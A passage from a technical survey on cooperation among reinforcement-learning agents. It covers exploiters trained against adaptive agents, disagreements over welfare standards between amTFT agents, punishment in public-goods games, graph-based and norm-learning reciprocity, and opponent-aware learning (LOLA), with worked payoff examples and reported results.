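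Opponents have learned to exploit agents that adapt quickly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to identify their partner's type and best-respond within a single episode. Other agents trained against them learned to extort them, much as the bully does in Chicken. By contrast, Lin and colleagues train an agent against frozen opponents that cooperate according to fixed reputation rules. They report that the agent can learn to discriminate between partners, even when it must first learn a model of the opponents.

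*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* trains its agent, DUOS, against exploiters. DUOS is a learned rule for updating a policy from the agent's own experience. In each of six rounds, the researchers freeze the rule and train an exploiter to maximise its own reward against it. The exploiter sees DUOS's current policy and chooses its own after DUOS has updated. The researchers then train the rule for another 200 steps against a mixture of partners that includes the exploiters trained so far.

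The researchers weight the exploiters by how much DUOS loses to them, not by how much they gain. These amounts are equal in a zero-sum game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent may lose a lot to a constant defector that earns little, and only a few tenths of a point to a careful cheat that earns more than a cooperator. Weighting by the agent's loss therefore favours protecting the agent over deterring exploiters.

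None of these works trains an exploiter with a memory against amTFT or CCC. Such an exploiter should learn to cheat just within each agent's tolerance. If it earned much more than that tolerance allows, the cause would be errors in the learned policies or value estimates, not the switching rule.

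## When two conditional cooperators disagree about what cooperation is, 2021 onwards

The theorems for amTFT and CCC assume exchangeability, meaning that any two cooperative policies work together. Lerer and Peysakhovich also require every pair of cooperative policies to divide the total reward in the same way. Otherwise, as they acknowledge, the players must also agree on which form of cooperation to use and how to split the gains. They leave that problem open, but note that a designer can train the cooperative policy on an objective other than the sum of rewards. Two designers who do so separately may choose different objectives, and each agent may then punish its partner for cooperating by a different standard.

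### One game, several standards

Suppose two players can work together in two ways. Plan A gives 8 points a round to player 1 and 2 points to player 2, or (8, 2) for short. Plan B gives (4, 4). If they don't both carry out the same plan, they are in conflict and get 1 point each.

A welfare function ranks such outcomes. The sum of payoffs ranks plan A higher, by 10 to 8. The worst-off player's payoff ranks plan B higher, by 4 to 2, and so does the product of the players' gains over conflict, by 9 (3 × 3) to 7 (7 × 1). All three functions are impartial, meaning they ignore which player gets which payoff.

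If the players can alternate between the plans, four well-known standards give four different answers:

| Standard | Rounds spent on plan A | Average payoffs | Does the choice depend on the units of reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum (utilitarian) | 100% | 8, 2 | Yes |
| Best result for the worst-off player (egalitarian) | 0% | 4, 4 | Yes |
| Highest product of gains over conflict (Nash) | 37.5% | 5.5, 3.25 | No |
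| Gains in proportion to each player's largest possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 46% | 5.85, 3.08 | No |

The last column matters because designers choose the scale of their agents' rewards. If player 1's designer divided all its rewards by four, the payoffs would be (2, 2) under plan A and (1, 4) under plan B. Plan B would now have the higher sum, and plan A would have the higher payoff for the worst-off player, although nothing else about the game had changed.

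The Nash standard avoids this problem, but under both it and the sum, improving a plan can hurt one of the players. For example, if plan A paid only (5, 2), the sum would favour plan B. Raising player 1's payoff from plan A to 8 would switch the choice to plan A and cut player 2's payoff from 4 to 2.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these standards and uses "normative disagreement" for cases where designers have trained their agents on incompatible ones. Welfare functions can at least rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial standard would pick (1, 11) over (15, 10).

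### Punishing a partner for cooperating

Suppose two players use tit-for-tat agents, but player 1's agent treats plan A as cooperation and player 2's treats plan B as cooperation. Each agent starts by playing its part in its own plan. If its partner doesn't play the other part in that plan, the agent refuses to work with it in the next round.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
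| 1 | Does its part in plan A | Does its part in plan B | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Refuses | Refuses | 1, 1 |
| 3 onwards | Refuses | Refuses | 1, 1 |

Both agents retaliate in round 2 for what happened in round 1, and then each keeps retaliating for the other's last refusal. Neither has tried to cheat or made a mistake. Either would have earned more by accepting the plan it liked less, which would have paid 4 points to player 1 or 2 points to player 2.

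Forgiveness can end retaliation that began with noise, but it doesn't help when the agents disagree about what cooperation is. When they stop retaliating, each goes back to its own plan and they repeat what happened in round 1.

An amTFT agent would not punish in this game, because its debit measures how much the partner gains by deviating. If agent 2 follows plan B when agent 1 expects plan A, agent 2 gets 1 point instead of 2, so its debit is negative. The two agents would keep attempting different plans and earn 1 point each.

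In other games, amTFT would punish. Suppose that mismatched plans paid (5, 3) instead of (1, 1). Agent 1 would count agent 2's 3 points as a gain of one, because plan A would give agent 2 only 2. Agent 2 would also count a gain of one for agent 1, which gets 5 points instead of 4. If both punish, their total falls to 2 points from 8, which is as much as plan B would give them.

### Agents from different designers

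Stastny and colleagues tested agents with partners from separate training runs. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, where one form of cooperation stands out, and two new games with several competing forms.

The simpler of the new games is an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach they get (4, 1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2, 2), and otherwise they get nothing. The sum of the payoffs is highest when both choose Bach, but the worst-off player gets the most when both choose Stravinsky. If they decide by a coin toss that both can see, they get (3, 1.5) on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), the coin toss would be best by every impartial standard, so the researchers concentrated on unequal games.

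The other is a version of Coins with two coins on the board at a time. Both players must step onto the "cooperation coin" at the same moment to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". The pair earns the most by always collecting the cooperation coin, but one player gains more from it than the other. Under a standard that also includes equality, the disadvantaged player can occasionally take a disagreement coin without being punished.

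Stastny and colleagues trained some amTFT agents to maximise the sum of rewards and others to maximise the sum minus a penalty for inequality. They replaced amTFT's selfish punishment with a policy that minimises the partner's reward. They also calculated debits from immediate rewards alone, because long rollouts had caused too many false alarms.

Each pair's score ranged from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible result, based on whichever of the two standards gave the higher figure. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In the two unequal games, scores were slightly lower when separately trained agents had the same standard and much lower when their standards differed. The table gives the amTFT scores in the unequal version of Coins, with one player's standard in the rows and the other's in the columns. Agents marked "either" could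 switch between the two standards.

| | Sum | Sum with inequality penalty | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two pairings with different standards, probably because the cooperation coin favours one player. If that player maximises the sum, it mistakes its partner's attempts to even out the payoffs by taking disagreement coins for defection and punishes them. With the standards reversed, the favoured player would tolerate those attempts, but its partner doesn't make any. Disagreement therefore seems to do the most harm when each agent's standard favours that agent, and self-interested designers are likely to choose such standards.

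The same problem can arise when designers don't choose a standard. Stastny and colleagues tested agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how the partner will learn. In the concert game, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. Even an explicit standard doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. Some amTFT agents trained to maximise the sum of the players' rewards in that game learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them.

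### Flexible agents and stubborn partners

Stastny and colleagues call the "either" agents norm-adaptive. Such an agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner seems to be following a different listed function, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of the listed functions explains.

This largely fixed the pairing that had scored 0.12, raising its score to 0.91 when the player that had maximised the sum became flexible, and to 0.69 when only the other player did. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common.

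Flexible agents would also do well with plans A and B. If each picks a plan at random and picks again after every mismatch, they lose one round on average before they agree. They are equally likely to settle on either plan, so they can expect about (6, 3) a round in a long game. They lose more rounds if each favours its own plan, averaging between four and five if each picks its preferred plan 90% of the time.

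But a partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the plan it prefers. The flexible agent keeps picking until it lands on that plan, and then stays with it. Ignoring the first few rounds, the designers face this choice:

| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists on plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is flexible | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Agent 1 insists on plan A | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of Chicken, so each designer wants to insist only if the other doesn't. In one equilibrium, the designers choose at random, with agent 1 insisting half the time and agent 2 insisting 40% of the time. One pair in five then ends up in permanent conflict.

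Stastny and colleagues argue that every unequal bargaining game has a trade-off of this kind. Suppose each plan is an equilibrium and each agent sticks to the plan that favours it. Agent 1 can then earn at most 4 points, because no policy does better for it against a partner committed to plan B. Similarly, agent 2 can earn at most 2. Each plan gives one agent more than its limit, so the agents can carry out either plan only if one of them gives way. A designer who expects the other agent to give way therefore has a reason to build an agent that sticks to its own plan.

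The paper states this limit for any two standards, but the argument covers only the case where each agent follows the standard that favours it. If each agent instead followed the standard that favours the other, both could do better, which would fit the score of 0.92. Stubborn agents can also fall well below the limit. If both permanently punish any departure from their own plan, each eventually earns no more than its minimax value.

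### Agreeing, guessing and bargaining

The designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function beforehand, as Clifton and Riché's L-TFT requires. But each would argue for the function that favours its own agent and would have a reason to misreport that agent's rewards. Under the Nash standard, for example, player 1's designer could claim that conflict is worth 3 points to player 1 instead of 1. The product would then appear to be 5 × 1 = 5 for plan A and 1 × 3 = 3 for plan B. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows its partner's rewards, but acknowledge that it would be hard to get designers to disclose them honestly.

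Agents that share a convention must also be able to learn the behaviour it calls for. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) studies agents from different groups that judge one another's reputations by a common rule. Some rules could sustain fair cooperation in theory, but agents trained under them did not learn it, even when the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper lost. Agents did learn to cooperate fairly under Stern Judging, a rule that counts it as good to help those in good standing and to refuse those in bad standing.

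An agent could instead work out its partner's standard and adopt it. If both agents do this at once, they swap standards and still disagree, like two people stepping aside for each other in a corridor. Norm-adaptive agents avoid swapping forever by choosing at random. An agent that always adapts also rewards stubborn partners, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2016 model does when it learns who should give way.

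Learning to cooperate with strangers doesn't by itself determine who should get more. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) counts two agents as successful if no efficient equilibrium would give them a better joint result, and plans A and B both meet that standard.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly addresses the exploitation of flexible agents. Each designer submits a program that can read the other program's code and has a default, such as insisting on plan A. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program names a set of alternatives it would accept, which can depend on how the other program chooses its set. If the sets overlap, the programs play the best outcome in the overlap, using a rule to choose if there are several. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

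The method guarantees each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. Here that is 4 for player 1, from plan B, and 2 for player 2, from plan A. When the defaults clash, player 1's program accepts any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 2 and itself at least 4. Player 2's program accepts any outcome that gives player 1 exactly 4 and itself at least 2. The only outcome both accept is (4, 2), which the players can reach by mixing the two plans with some rounds of conflict. Player 1 offers player 2 no more than plan A would give it, so the offer doesn't reward player 2 for insisting on plan B.

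DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no player expects to lose by accepting these extra outcomes, provided it is certain that the other won't punish it. They also show that players may get no more than this minimum. In the example, that would be a total of 6 points, compared with 2 in conflict and 8 or 10 under the two plans. The agents also need to read each other's code, while an amTFT agent sees only its partner's moves.

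In some games, one player can impose a standard without its partner's agreement. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, work out which relationships between the two players' expected payoffs one player can enforce whatever the other does. In one of their examples, two unequal players can help each other at a cost. A player can sometimes force the payoffs to be equal, but it can't enforce a proportional standard based on what each player's actions cost. A designer who preferred the proportional standard would therefore still need the partner's cooperation.

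### People and learning agents with unequal payoffs

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on how people play unequal social dilemmas. People generally cooperated less when payoffs were unequal. Several studies found that the disadvantaged player defected more often, but one found that players with high rewards were particularly unlikely to cooperate. Another reported that people needed an arrangement to be fair before they would cooperate, but disagreed about what was fair. These findings concern how often people cooperate, so they give little indication of how people would choose between plans A and B.

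Demir and colleagues also trained agents in unequal games. In their version of Coins, one player gets 1.5 points for each coin it takes and loses 3 when its partner takes a coin of the player's colour. The other gets 0.5 and loses 1. If the players collect 100 coins, half of each colour, and each takes only its own, the high-reward player earns 75 points and the other earns 25. If the high-reward player takes all 100, it earns 150 and the other loses 50. The total is 100 points either way, so an agent trained to maximise the sum might learn that taking its partner's coins is cooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich's condition on how cooperative policies divide the reward excludes such games.

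Aiming for equal rewards causes other problems. In one of Demir and colleagues' examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays loyal, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. An agent that compares the two prison sentences would treat the betrayer as the victim.

Similar errors appeared when Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest, half of them earning 0.5 points per apple and half 1.5. With one equality-based reward, the low earners stopped moving. With another, they seem to have aimed their beams mainly at the high earners, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

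Demir and colleagues' remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing by its own past results. If e is a running measure of an agent's recent reward, its rescaled value is

$$\hat e = \frac{e - e_{\min}}{e_{\max} - e_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values so far. If each prisoner's sentences are rescaled over the full range of possible outcomes, mutual cooperation scores 0.67 for both. The researchers also gave some agents a stronger incentive to be fair if their actions had larger effects, and let agents share estimates of one another's rewards instead of seeing them all. With these changes, agents cooperated more in the unequal versions of both games.

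Rescaling is also a choice of fairness standard, similar to Kalai–Smorodinsky. On a scale from conflict to each player's best payoff, plan A gives the players 100% and 33%, and plan B gives them 43% and 100%. Plan B is slightly more equal, but player 1's designer could still object to it. The measure also depends on the rewards an agent has seen. An agent whose partner has always robbed it may never have seen a high reward, so a poor result can look close to its best. All the agents in each experiment trained with the same method, so none of them faced a partner with a different standard of fairness.

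## Reciprocity among many agents and the targeting of punishment, 1988–2026

A player who stops cooperating in a two-player game hurts only its partner and itself, but in a larger group it usually hurts everyone. Suppose five players each choose whether to put 1 point into a pot. An organiser triples the pot and shares it equally among all five, including those who put in nothing.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
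|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | | 0 |

Each contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to each of the five players, so contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 whatever the others do, although it raises the group's total by 2. A lone free-rider earns 2.4 instead of 2. If the other four stop contributing in reply, everyone earns 0. If only one of them stops, the free-rider loses 0.6, but so does each of the three who still contribute. A fine of more than 0.4 on the free-rider alone would deter free-riding without hurting the rest.

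Withdrawing contributions also punishes a free-rider less as the group grows. With n players, each contribution returns 3/n to a free-rider, who saves 1 − 3/n by not contributing. In a group of five, one player's withdrawal is enough to outweigh that saving, but in a group of 30, ten players must withdraw.

### How many others must contribute?

A tit-for-tat player in a group needs a rule for what to do when some of the others contribute and some don't. One option is to contribute in the first round, and after that only if at least a fraction θ of the others contributed in the round before. N. V. Joshi studied such threshold rules in 1987. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson did so in 1988, using an evolutionary model in which groups play the game repeatedly and strategies that earn more become more common. They examined whether reciprocators can spread when most players never contribute.

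The five-player game shows why this is difficult. Take reciprocators who insist that everyone contribute, make up a share p of the population, and join groups at random. A reciprocator loses 1 − 3/n in the first round compared with a free-rider. It gains 2 points in each later round, but only if all n − 1 others are reciprocators too. Over T rounds, reciprocators do better than free-riders if

$$2(T-1)\,p^{\,n-1} > 1 - \frac{3}{n}.$$

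For a game of 100 rounds, this gives the following:

| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed before they spread |
|---|---|
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 90% |

In Axelrod's two-player game, also over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat players need to be only about 0.5% of the population.

Reciprocators meet each other more often when groups consist of relatives, who tend to inherit the same strategy. Boyd and Richerson found that relatedness helps much less in larger groups. In their model, reciprocity is unlikely to spread in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

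That result is probably too pessimistic. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, point out that the earlier model gave every pair in a group the same relatedness and ignored how relatives cluster. In a population of small groups linked by migration, two members who share a gene probably live among others who have it, so some groups contain many reciprocators even when reciprocators are rare overall. The relatedness R that they need is then roughly

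$$R \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\theta)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{(T-1)\,v_\theta}{-v_0}\right) - \ln(1-\theta)},$$

where $v_\theta$ is what a contributor earns per round when a fraction θ of the group contributes, and $v_0$ is the loss of a contributor whom almost nobody joins. With a tripled pot and 100 rounds, R is about 0.15 for θ = 0.4 and 0.25 for θ = 0.8. First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125 and half-siblings 0.25.

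Undemanding reciprocators therefore spread more easily, but they also tolerate more free-riding. Suppose that all five players contribute as long as at least two others do. If two players switch to free-riding, they earn 1.8 each, while the three remaining contributors earn 0.8 each. None of the three gains by stopping, because the other two would then stop as well. Boyd and colleagues compare this to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They think near-universal cooperation is more likely to depend on punishing free-riders.

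Later simulations also found that group size matters. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (2015) reports that the success of these strategies, which include a proportional tit-for-tat, depends critically on group size. In small groups they fare much as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (2016) likewise found more cooperation in small groups, and also when players remember more of the past.

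These are models of evolution, but a reinforcement learner surrounded by selfish learners is in a similar position. Its first contributions reduce its own reward, and it gets nothing back until enough of the others contribute too.

### Aiming at one player

In groups of people, too, early defections lead to more defections until contributions are close to zero, according to experiments with a shared resource summarised in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002). Contributions hold steady if players can punish defectors.

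People can also direct reciprocity at particular individuals without formal fines. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public-goods game. After each round, every player also played a Prisoner's Dilemma with two neighbours on a ring. Players cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the public good, and low contributors gave more to it after both neighbours had defected against them.

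This works only if players know who free-rode. A contributor who earns 1.4 in the five-player game knows that one of the other four gave nothing, but not which one. If the group then fines one of its five members at random, a free-rider has a one in five chance of being fined. The fine must exceed 2 points instead of 0.4 to deter free-riding, and four times out of five it falls on a contributor. An agent like CCC, which sees only its own rewards, would have this problem in any group. In a game like Harvest, a shortage may also have several causes, since many players can each take a few too many apples. Foolproof Cooperative Learning avoids the problem by letting every agent see all actions and rewards.

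Punishers also lose points by punishing. Suppose imposing a fine takes 0.3 points from the punisher and makes the free-rider contribute again. Each of the four contributors then gains 0.6 points a round, so any of them would profit from imposing the fine, but each would profit more if another did it. In a group of 30, each gains only 0.1 points a round, and the punisher needs three rounds to break even. Yet people punish even in one-shot games, which *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis et al., 2003) describes as an evolutionary puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that punishers lose points only when there is someone to punish, whereas contributors give up points every round. Players can also limit their losses by punishing only if enough others will join in, but to find out how many would, someone has to punish first or send a costly signal.

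When players punish by withholding contributions, others may mistake the punishment for free-riding. Suppose player A fails to contribute once by accident. A, D and E tolerate one missing contribution, but B and C tolerate none, so B and C stop contributing in the next round. A, D and E then see two missing contributions and stop as well, and nobody contributes from then on. A fine avoids this problem if everyone can tell that it is a fine.

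### When help travels in a circle

Withdrawing help from a free-rider also requires that the victim was helping it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies games where this may not be so. In the game Collect, four agents each live in a separate room where coins appear. An agent gets 2 points whenever anyone picks up a coin of its colour, and loses 1 point when it picks up a coin of another colour. In the circular version, agent A's room contains only B's coins, B's only C's, C's only D's, and D's only A's. All four gain if everyone collects, but no agent can repay the one that helps it.

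Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here. A helps B, gets nothing back from B and stops, although B may be helping C just as it should. Le Gléau and colleagues extended amTFT's combination of learned policies and a switching rule to handle such cases. Their agent keeps two graphs, in which an arrow from one agent to another has a weight between 0 and 1. One graph shows how much each agent could help each of the others, and the second shows how much it is helping them now. At each step, the agent decides whom to help as follows:

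1. It adjusts how much it is willing to help each other agent, according to how much that agent has been giving to anyone.
2. It adjusts how much help it will give in total, according to how much it has been receiving from anyone.
3. It treats these amounts as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow that can leave it and come back to it through the other agents.
4. It helps each agent by the amount that this flow sends there.

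The first two steps use a graded tit-for-tat. If $a$ is how much the agent gives and $b$ is what it is responding to, then

$$a_t = \alpha\, a_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\left[r_t + (1-r_t)\, b_{t-1}\right].$$

With α = 0.6, the agent moves 40% of the way at each step towards a target slightly more generous than $b$. The generosity $r$ starts at 0.3 and falls when the agent gives more than it gets. It also rises occasionally at random so that cooperation can restart. If $r$ stayed at 0.3, the agent would end up giving a permanent free-rider 30% of full help. In tests, free-riders exploited the version with constant generosity.

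Before the game, the agent learns a separate policy for every combination of agents it might help, by maximising the sum of its own reward and theirs. The number of combinations doubles with each extra agent, so the method suits only small groups.

The table gives results for the circular game in points per 100 steps. Total reward is for all four agents when they use the same strategy. The other two scores are group versions of IncentC and Safety.

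| Strategy | Total reward | Partner's gain from cooperating | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Always cooperates | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |
| Graph-based, detecting help for itself | 57.9 | −16.0 | −14.1 |

The graph solves the problem of indirect repayment. When the four agents formed two pairs whose members could help each other directly, ordinary tit-for-tat did almost as well as the graph-based version, with a total of 64.1 compared with 67.1.

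The last row comes from a separate test in which the agent had to detect for itself who was helping whom. When Le Gléau and colleagues supplied that information, the same version scored 14.5 for the partner's gain and 0.3 for Safety. When the agent had to detect it, free-riders could exploit the agent almost as badly as they could exploit an unconditional cooperator.

The detection formula suggests why. It rates agent i's help to agent j by

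$$\left[\frac{Q_{i\to j}(s,a) - Q_{i\to i}(s,a)}{V_{i\to j}(s) - V_{i\to i}(s)}\right]^+,$$

where $i \to j$ marks the values for a policy that helps j, $i \to i$ marks those for a selfish policy, and the plus sign turns negative results into zero. Suppose A stands still in the circular game. Its room contains none of its own coins, so both selfish values are about zero. The helping Q-value assumes that A will start helping at the next step, so standing still only delays the benefit and reduces the value by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives A a score of about 0.99 out of 1, and it does so again at every step, even if A never helps anyone. The debit in amTFT also assumes that cooperation resumes at the next step, but amTFT adds up the small differences over time, while this agent averages its scores.

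Even with perfect detection, the agents can't punish a free-rider in a pure circle without harming others. If A helps B, B helps C, C helps D and D stops helping A, then C should stop helping D. B then sees that C is giving nothing and stops helping C, and A stops helping B for the same reason. The agents can isolate D only if the game allows another route, such as a smaller circle of A, B and C.

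### Learning what the group punishes

In graph-based tit-for-tat, designers still have to define what counts as help. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn which behaviour to punish from what the group already punishes. They can't see one another's rewards or policies and share only a public record of sanctions.

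Each agent can fire a beam at others nearby. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If the target is hit again while the mark lasts, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points. Whenever one agent has another in range, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict, from a single image, whether the group would punish in that situation. An act therefore counts as punishable if the group has punished similar acts before, whether or not it harms anyone.

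The agent then gets an extra reward for siding with the group:

| Agent's choice | Classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50% or more | Classifier puts it below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | +α | −β |
| Doesn't fire | 0 | 0 |

In most of the experiments β is twice α. Because the designers reward agents for punishing, no agent has to bear the burden of punishing without compensation. The experiments therefore don't show that selfish agents would do so.

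Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents have to agree on a task as well as share the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double reward from red berries, and the other half from green. In a new version of Cleanup, the river has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind instead of cleaning both equally.

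In both Cleanup and Allelopathic Harvest, groups of these agents earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common berry came to make up more than half of all berries on average. The agents fired about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from a change in whom they hit.

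They checked this by comparing an agent's chance of being hit when it plants the dominant colour with its chance when it free-rides and its chance when it plants the second most common colour. A large difference gives a learner a clear reason to conform, which another agent can't provide by withdrawing from the whole group.

The agents could assign blame easily because each agent's color showed what it had last done. An agent that planted a red berry turned red, and one that ate could turn grey. The experiments therefore test whether agents can learn whom to punish when the evidence is visible. They do not show how agents would trace a shortage to its cause without such evidence.

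Chance also partly determined what each group learned to punish. The classifier amplifies whatever pattern appears early in training, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Agents also fire to compete for food, and those shots enter the public record as disapproval too.

Further tests in Cleanup showed that the method is somewhat fragile. The researchers normally stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that stray shots at cooperative agents may train the classifier to recommend punishing cooperation, or that the classifier may lose its ability to recognise free-riding once it becomes rare. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the public record.

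### Networks of learners

Agents can play in pairs with a limited set of neighbours instead of punishing within a large group. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), Son, Hailes and Musolesi placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. An agent saw only its current opponent's previous move, which the opponent might have made against a different agent.

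More connections led to more defection. In networks with random links, most groups ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20%, or about six neighbours each. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, so it has less reason to value a partner's future cooperation. In their game, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.2, and they argue that extra neighbours have much the same effect as lowering γ.

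Defection also increased in networks where the average number of neighbours stayed at four, so the number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. In those networks, the researchers rewired some links to distant agents, which shortened the paths across the network. They conclude that defection spreads faster along short paths. But rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents who share neighbours, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of path length.

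In a second experiment, any agent could choose any other as its partner. When agents saw only one past move, adding the opponent's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions, significantly less than without it, even though recognising opponents could help agents punish the right player. Son and colleagues suggest that a defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it chooses, while a cooperator chosen by several defectors has to learn to retaliate against each one separately. With five or ten past moves, cooperation rose above 50% and identity no longer made a significant difference.

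Without identities, groups that saw five or ten past moves took longer to reach their highest level of cooperation than groups that saw one. Defectors could use the longer record to pick victims who wouldn't retaliate, because agents that punish defectors have defections on their own records and unconditional cooperators have almost none.

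## Reciprocity that training produces without being programmed, 2017–2026

Most of the agents described so far reciprocate because a designer wrote a switching rule or rewarded them for matching their partners. An ordinary learner could in principle discover reciprocity without this help, since two reciprocators earn more than two defectors, but it often doesn't. Researchers have looked for changes in training that lead learners to discover it.

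Researchers also need a way to recognise reciprocity. Two agents that always cooperate behave just like two tit-for-tat players until one of them defects, so high scores between trained agents are weak evidence of reciprocity.

### Why self-play settles on defection

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the simplest case, in which two policy-gradient learners play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember only the last round. One round of memory is enough to play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. The conditions favoured cooperation, because each game began as if both players had just cooperated and lasted 20 rounds on average. Even so, the learners cooperated reliably only when the game was no longer a dilemma, because the payoff for cheating a cooperator was so low that cooperating was each player's best move anyway.

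A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose mutual cooperation pays −1, mutual defection −2, a lone defector 0 and its partner −3. Cooperating then always takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 2. The agent cooperates with probability q after its partner cooperates and with probability p after its partner defects. An untrained partner hardly responds to the agent's moves, so treat it as cooperating with a fixed probability y. In a long game the agent averages

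$$V_1 = -2 + 2y - [qy + p(1-y)].$$

The agent earns more by lowering both q and p, so each learner drifts towards constant defection.

In evolutionary models, a few tit-for-tat players can spread because they sometimes meet each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that this argument doesn't apply to learning in pairs, where a learner has no other reciprocators to meet.

### Anticipating the partner's next learning step

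Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, kept the selfish rewards and changed the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, has an agent maximise what it will earn after its partner's next learning step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two players' policy parameters, the agent maximises

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

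where η is the assumed size of the partner's step. The agent can influence that step, because its own policy determines which changes will pay off for the partner.

In the example above, the partner gains 2(q − p) − 1 by cooperating more, so it learns to cooperate only if q exceeds p by more than 1/2. The table shows how the agent's learning rule changes q and p when q, p and y all start at 1/2.

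| | Push from the agent's current reward | Push from the partner's expected learning |
|---|---|---|
| q (cooperate after cooperation) | −1/2 | +4η |
| p (cooperate after defection) | −1/2 | −4η |

A selfish learner uses only the first column and lowers both probabilities. If η is above 1/8, a LOLA agent raises q and lowers p, moving towards tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues looked for reciprocity in the agents' learned probabilities of cooperating. In most of 50 training runs, LOLA agents cooperated at the start and then copied their partner's previous move. The researchers put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81.0% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for selfish learners. Selfish pairs averaged −1.98 points a round with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is consistent with only one cooperative pair out of 50, so the 20.8% can't be the share of selfish pairs that cooperated. LOLA pairs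 averaged −1.06, or −1.17 when they had to estimate the gradients from play.

The next table gives average payoffs per round, with the row player's first. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

| | Selfish learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

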